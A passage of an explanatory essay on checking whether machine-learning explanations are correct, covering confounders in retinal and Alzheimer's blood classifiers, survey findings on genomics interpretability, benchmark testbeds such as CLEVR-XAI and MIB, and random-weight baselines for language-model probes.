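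Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might track a confounder instead of the disease. For example, blood cells that break down in the tube release their own DNA, so the lengths may depend on how long a sample waited before processing. If patients gave blood at a busy clinic and healthy volunteers at a research appointment, a classifier could pick up the difference in waiting time. Goodfire took some precautions. Patients and controls in the original group were similar in age and sex, and the model used the ranking of regions within each person instead of the raw lengths. Ranking removes anything that lengthens all the fragments equally, but not an effect that is stronger in some regions than in others.

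Staff collected the OPTIMA samples differently from those of the original group, so OPTIMA helps exclude quirks of a single batch. But both studies come from Oxford, and the same difference between patients and volunteers could exist in each. Goodfire also tried the final model, with all three kinds of features, on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. An artefact of how the Alzheimer's samples were collected would give the same result, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

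Goodfire and Prima Mente both benefit from a positive finding. *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* presents Prima Mente as a Goodfire customer that wants to move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. This is a good reason to wait for the larger studies that Goodfire says are under way, and preferably also for one by a laboratory with no stake in the result, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

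### What each check excludes

The two cases suggest an order of work for anyone who thinks a classifier has discovered something. Each check excludes a different mistake.

| Check | What it excludes | Sex from the retina | Alzheimer's from blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the cue | an explanation too vague to be wrong | branches, dark ring and others | fragment length |
| Measure it without the network | a difference that exists only in the heatmaps | five of 14 confirmed | sequencing gives the lengths |
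| Build a simple classifier from it | a real difference too small to matter | 0.80 with 42 features | 11 features |
| Test on another source | chance, and quirks of one collection | done for networks, not for Delavari and colleagues' features | 0.78 on 25 people |
| Look for collection artefacts | differences in handling that recur in every source | partly, in schoolchildren | mostly open |
| Change the cue and nothing else | a cue that merely accompanies the real one | not done | estimated from gradients |

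The fifth check is the hardest, because nobody can list every possible artefact. *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) describes how a network can infer ethnicity from hue if two clinics' cameras produce slightly different hues and one clinic's patients mostly belong to one ethnic group. The paper proposes a model that represents the patient and the camera separately, so that a researcher can change one without changing the other.

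A simple calculation is often enough for factors that somebody has recorded. Suppose the two classes are equally large, and let *T* be the total variation distance between them on some factor, which is half the sum of the differences between their shares in each category. A classifier that knew only this factor could be right at most

(1 + *T*) / 2

of the time. In Delavari and colleagues' diabetic patients, men and women differed in ethnicity by *T* = 0.09, so ethnicity alone could give at most 54.5% accuracy. The networks reached 66% and 69%, so they must have used something else. The researchers did not match the sexes by camera or clinic, so the same calculation isn't available for those.

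A cue can also mislead when it reflects real biology. In Yamashita and colleagues' study of adults, 69.5% of the men smoked but only 15.1% of the women. Smokers' retinas looked more masculine than non-smokers' overall, but not among men or women separately. A network that recognised only sex, and predicted that every man smoked and no woman did, would be right about smoking 77% of the time. It would pass the first four checks on any population with similar habits without revealing anything about what smoking does to the eye. Sex may itself be partly a proxy for a simpler trait, the length of the eyeball. Men's eyes are longer on average, and *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* links more masculine retinas to longer eyeballs within each sex.

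Researchers can learn whether a network uses a cue by changing that cue in the input and running the network again. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a way to generate altered retinal images. The generator may change several features together, so to test vessel branches alone, researchers would still have to add branches without altering the colour. For the blood test, a computer could discard some of a patient's fragments until the remaining lengths matched those of a healthy person, then run Pleiades again.

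If researchers change the circumstances instead, they learn where the cue comes from. They could split one person's blood into two tubes, process one immediately and the other a day later, and compare the classifier's outputs. A large difference would make the Alzheimer's result look much more like a shortcut. This test needs no access to the network and no new patients.

### Validation by anecdote

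Few researchers go this far. In *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (June 2026), Shasha Zhou, Mingyu Huang and Ke Li surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that matched a search for explanation methods and genomics. They used a language model to extract the details from each paper, and a person who checked 100 of the papers agreed with the model's output 98% of the time.

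In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one explanation method. Nearly half of the papers relied on visual inspection to judge whether the explanation was right. Most reported one to three successes without mentioning how many other cases the researchers had examined. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation in a laboratory. The search was broad, and terms such as "attention mechanism" probably brought in some papers that use attention only as part of a network. Those papers would have less reason to test an explanation, so the figures may slightly understate how well the other papers tested theirs.

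Zhou, Huang and Li also ran their own test on transcription factors, which are proteins that attach to DNA at short, characteristic sequences. They trained three kinds of network to predict where five of these proteins attach, then applied five explanation methods. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive binding sequence, the highlighted stretch usually overlapped the known site by more than half. For SP1 and TBP, it hardly ever overlapped the site at all. Even so, for most of the proteins it would have been easy to find three successful examples to show in a paper.

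The explanation methods may have failed on SP1 and TBP because the networks didn't rely on the binding sites. SP1 attaches in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. The researchers matched their negative examples by chromosome and length, but they don't mention matching them by composition. A network could therefore have predicted SP1 binding by counting Gs and Cs across the whole sequence. A faithful explanation of that network would spread importance over the sequence and miss the binding site. In the deletion test, masking the highest-ranked letters barely changed the prediction for either protein, which is consistent with no single stretch mattering much.

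Zhou, Huang and Li sort their recommendations by the effort they require. They argue that every paper should use at least three methods of different kinds, compare them with random scores and with shuffled sequences, choose the measure of success in advance, and report results for all the test examples. If the methods strongly disagree, researchers should stop there. This rule is cautious, but two methods that answer different questions can disagree without either being wrong, and methods can agree because they share a fault, such as highlighting whatever is conspicuous.

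With moderate effort, researchers can mask the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and compare the effect with that of masking random parts. Those who can do laboratory work should sample sites across the whole range of importance scores, including the lowest, and register their selection beforehand. Testing only the highest-scoring sites can show that a method is sometimes right, but not how much it misses.

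## How far do results from a testbed carry over to other models?

A geneticist who wants to explain a network that predicts binding sites can choose a method that did well on a testbed. But the correct explanation of this network isn't known, so the geneticist has to assume that the method will be accurate here too.

A method that fails on a testbed does not work for every model. Haufe and colleagues, who recommend testbeds, accept that a success proves much less, because no benchmark can cover every realistic setting. But the geneticist cares about one network. A method that fails on cartoon birds could still be right about DNA, so a failure, like a success, matters here only if it carries over to that network.

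Suppose the geneticist thinks the method is equally likely to be right or wrong about the network. Let *a* be the chance that the method passes the testbed if it is right about the network, and *b* the chance that it passes if it is wrong. After a pass, the probability that it is right is *a* / (*a* + *b*). After a failure, it is (1 − *a*) / (2 − *a* − *b*). The table uses invented numbers.

| Testbed | *a* | *b* | Right, after a pass | Right, after a failure |
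|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the network | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 11% |
| Very easy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Strange, so most methods fail | 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% | 47% |
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Passing a very easy test means little, because bad methods pass too, but failing it is a bad sign. Yang and Kim argued that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Their argument requires *a*, the probability that a sound method passes the test, to be high. If sound methods often fail as well, a failure is almost no evidence of how a method will perform on other models.

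### Simple tests that sound methods can fail

A simple testbed can still be unusual enough to make a sound method fail. AttributionLab's handmade colour detector ignores even the shades closest to the ones it detects, so a method that relies on gradual changes could fail on it. Unusual inputs can cause the same problem. LIME's segments make sense for a photograph but not for a background of random noise.

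The timing of a planted rule also matters. In the test with planted decision trees, researchers trained the SAEs before planting the rules that the SAEs failed to find. Researchers normally train an SAE on the finished model, so this failure is weak evidence about how SAEs perform in ordinary use.

For other methods, adding a rule late makes the test too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models given extra training on one narrow topic or behaviour. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations on unrelated text from the altered model's activations on the same text. The difference revealed the purpose of the extra training so clearly that an automated investigator did much better with it than with black-box tests. The paper warns that these traces are artificially strong, because ordinary training covers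 many goals and should leave weaker, more scattered traces. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the extra training.

Success on such a model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on ordinary models. Failure is more informative if the method had a fair chance to detect the change, because a method that misses an unusually strong signal will probably miss a weak one.

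### CLEVR-XAI

If results carry over, different testbeds should rank the same methods in roughly the same order. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) reports a ranking that contradicts earlier work.

Their pictures are computer-drawn scenes with three to ten solid objects on a grey surface. A network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A correct heatmap should put most of its importance on the sphere, so the researchers calculated

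mass accuracy = (importance on the target object) / (importance in the whole picture).

They used about 40,000 simple questions of this kind and 100,000 complex ones that involve comparing or counting objects. The network answered 98% of the simple questions correctly. The table gives mass accuracy for those correctly answered questions, along with the results of Adebayo and colleagues' random-weight tests.

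| Method | On the target | On any object | Random-weight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | depends on the signs |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | fail |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.58 | 0.73 | fail |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | pass |
| GradCAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | pass |

The two methods that failed the random-weight tests beat the two that passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that random-weight tests are too far removed from real predictions to rank methods. That may be true, but the random-weight tests also measure something different from the testbed. They check whether a heatmap depends on the weights, while the testbed checks where the heatmap places importance.

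The scenes show that guided backpropagation is more than an edge detector. About four fifths of the importance it gives to objects falls on the target. The other objects have edges too, so it must also respond to the question. This agrees with the later finding that it passes random-weight tests when the pictures contain two objects. The earlier conclusion about it came from pictures with one main object and didn't carry over to scenes with several.

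GradCAM's very low score may not carry over either. Its heatmaps are coarse, and many of the targets are small. On targets of more than 1,000 pixels, its mass accuracy rises from 0.09 to 0.29. GradCAM also averages the gradient over all positions in the picture. This loses little information in the many image classifiers that average over positions anyway. But the network in CLEVR-XAI uses the question to compare pairs of positions, so the averaging probably discards much of what is relevant to the question.

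The other scores are best cases, because the researchers used the answer key to choose each method's settings. Integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 with the usual black baseline. SmoothGrad scored 0.60 but would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. LRP did very poorly when every layer used only one of its standard rules, even though that rule works well on text. A geneticist without an answer key could easily pick the wrong settings. Samek also helped develop LRP, the highest-scoring method, which is another reason to check whether the result holds elsewhere.

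Arras and colleagues found that explanation methods ranked in nearly the same order on simple and complex questions. This suggests the scoring is reliable, but both sets of questions used the same network and scenes. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that rankings agreed well between copies of a network saved at different points in one training run, but differed widely between network designs, datasets and ways of scoring. Agreement within one testbed therefore doesn't reliably predict agreement between testbeds.

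Averaging over many tests doesn't solve this, because a method that ranks first on one measure and ninth on another has the same average rank as a method that ranks fifth on both. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) recommends reporting how much a method's ranks vary as well as their average. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that a result about stability belongs to one combination of model and method and should not be generalised to either one alone.

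### A planted circuit beside natural models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), allows a direct comparison for circuits. It ran the same methods on a transformer with a planted circuit and on ordinary language models. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

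In the planted model, the researchers knew which connections belonged to the circuit. They scored each method by the chance that it rated a connection in the circuit above one outside it. For the ordinary models, they had to use a faithfulness score, which compares the outputs of a proposed circuit *C* with those of the whole model:

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* measures the preference for one name over the other, *N* is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every signal replaced. If the circuit behaves like the whole model, *f* is 1. The score is the average distance of *f* from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

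| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, signals from altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

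Exact patching replaces one connection at a time and measures the effect, whereas EAP estimates the effect from gradients. Exact patching did worse than random choice on the planted circuit but was the best method on GPT-2, so a method that fails on a simple planted case can still get an excellent score on a natural model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they gave exact patching too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections separately may miss how they work together.

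Success did not always carry over either. The information flow routes method picks out connections with similar signals at both ends, without changing anything in the model. It matched EAP with integrated gradients on the planted circuit, but was far behind it on GPT-2 and slightly worse than random choice on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

The published scores cover ten methods on all three of these models. The planted circuit's scores have a rank correlation of about zero with GPT-2's and 0.65 with Qwen's. GPT-2 and Qwen, the two natural models, correlate at only 0.47, so by these figures the planted circuit is no worse a guide to Qwen than GPT-2 is. But without exact patching, the natural models correlate at 0.89, and the planted circuit correlates with them at 0.35 and 0.58. Ten methods are too few to establish how well planted circuits predict results on natural models.

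The change of score may explain part of the disagreement. EAP with average signals did slightly better on the planted circuit than EAP with signals from altered prompts, but on GPT-2 its error was about ten times as large. Mueller and colleagues expected altered prompts to do better on natural models, because the scoring test uses altered prompts too. That advantage disappeared when they could compare the circuits with a known answer. Since the worse of two circuits sometimes gets the better score on behavioural tests like this one, the planted result may be more trustworthy here.

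The benchmark's other half tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable. On two-digit addition, no method located a "carry the one" variable in Gemma-2 better than chance. The methods may have missed it, or Gemma-2 may add without using such a variable. If researchers had planted the variable, they would know that the methods had missed it.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on the same benchmark, reports large improvements from methods that allow non-linear translations between activations and variables. These improvements may be real advances, but such flexible translations could also raise scores by themselves.

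### Sparse autoencoders fail in similar ways

The evidence that testbed results carry over is better for SAEs. SAEs miss many planted features, and in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, SAE features were no better than single neurons for locating variables in language models. On easy school science questions, locating the answer in Gemma-2 with neurons had an average accuracy of 82% across layers, compared with 70% with SAE features.

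In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data in which features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. SAEs trained on it had several problems already known from language models. For example, they could reconstruct the activations well without learning good features, and they worked poorly as a basis for detecting concepts. This supports using artificial data to study those problems, although the same symptom can have different causes.

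In the testbed, one design, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstructions by exploiting noise from overlapping features, without learning the true features. This problem would be hard to recognise in a language model, where the better reconstructions might pass for progress. That it also happens in language models is still a prediction.

Researchers can also use artificial data to test the benchmarks they use on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets up such a test with 35 trained SAEs, three deliberately damaged ones, and a perfect one built from the true features. If a benchmark fails to rank the perfect SAE above the damaged ones, there is little reason to trust it on a language model.

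### Defining a correct explanation

Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem before they design a method. They propose six steps: ask users what they need to know, turn this into a formal definition, design a method that fits the definition, prove what the method does, test it where the answer is known, and only then improve qualities such as robustness. The case for a method would then rest on proofs as well as testbed results.

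A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including models that nobody has tested. For instance, Haufe and colleagues describe extensions of the activation pattern to non-linear models. Under stated conditions, these extensions assign importance only to features associated with the label.

It is hard to know whether a real case meets the conditions. For example, recommending the smallest change in a person's circumstances that would alter a decision generally requires the complete causal structure behind the data, which people rarely know and can't learn from observational data. So instead of asking whether a testbed resembles the real model, we have to ask whether the assumptions fit the real data.

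The definition can also be wrong. Haufe and colleagues concede that no formal test can show that a definition captures what users want, and they suggest seeking agreement among users and experts. Their minimum requirement, taken literally, rules out features that determine the label only in combination.

Some critics doubt that there is one correct answer. *Order in the Court* (2021) points out that a ranking of words by importance captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. Scoring methods by their agreement with only one of these rankings would make good methods look bad. Different users also need different information. A regulator may want to know whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, while a developer may only want to know which inputs the model could do without.

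This is a good argument against a single answer key for all purposes. It is much weaker against an answer key for one precise question. Whether painting over the tag changes the horse classifier's output has the same answer for everyone who asks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view. Once researchers have fixed the questions *q*, the kinds of explanation they will accept, and a measure of error *D*, they can score an explanation *e* by its average error,

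*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(true answer to *q*, answer that *e* gives to *q*).

If several explanations still tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Researchers could also choose questions that favour their own method. The paper says its framework can't prevent this but would make the choice visible.

Explanation methods can disagree even when they have nearly the same purpose. *Order in the Court* found an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which both estimate Shapley values. Different baselines might explain some of this disagreement.

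Whether a person will understand an explanation depends on the person, so researchers can't determine it from an answer key. They have to test the explanation with the people who will use it.

### Comparing the model with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance, found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and proposes checking explanation methods in a similar way, by running the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights.

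Let *T* be a score for how well the explanation fits, and suppose *k* of *B* random networks score at least as high as the real one. Then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If 7 of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, and the result could easily be an accident of the method. If none matches, 20 random networks are enough for a *p* of 0.048. The advantage over a testbed is that the comparison uses the model a developer wants to understand.

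The paper tests this on BERT, an older language model, using linear probes to detect whether film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. The words of a review already indicate a lot about its tone, and such a network still preserves some of that information.

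For the same reason, failing the test shows only that the probe's success is no evidence that training put the information there. The trained model may still contain it. Passing is weak evidence too, because a random network is easy to outperform. Two incompatible circuits could both outperform every random network, and the test would not help to choose between them. The paper calls the check "a low bar". Harder comparisons, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained copy, each rule out a different mistake.

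### Explanations that make predictions

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee and colleagues argue that an explanation should not only fit well but also be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. There must be a possible result that would prove it wrong, it must hold up across runs and kinds of input, and it must predict what the model will do in cases nobody has tried.

They judge that none of four common types of method (SAEs, concept bottlenecks, attention and probes) currently meets all three standards. SAEs do badly on reproducibility because their features depend on the text used to train them. In one case, a feature linked to refusing requests appeared in chat conversations but did not generalise to ordinary web text. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on earlier studies, and several are only "maybe".

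Testing an explanation's predictions is the best substitute for an answer key. Both readings of the neuron can be reproducible, so a researcher can only choose between them by testing their different predictions about female doctors. This doesn't require knowing anything else about how the model works. The geneticist could similarly predict that scrambling one stretch of DNA will sharply lower the network's score and that scrambling another will not, then test both predictions.

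A correct prediction doesn't prove that an explanation describes the network's mechanism, because someone who had studied only the network's inputs and outputs might have predicted the same result. The explanation should at least predict better than a black-box baseline. Predictions also can't distinguish between two explanations that agree on every input anyone can construct, unless the explanations disagree about the effect of changing the activations.
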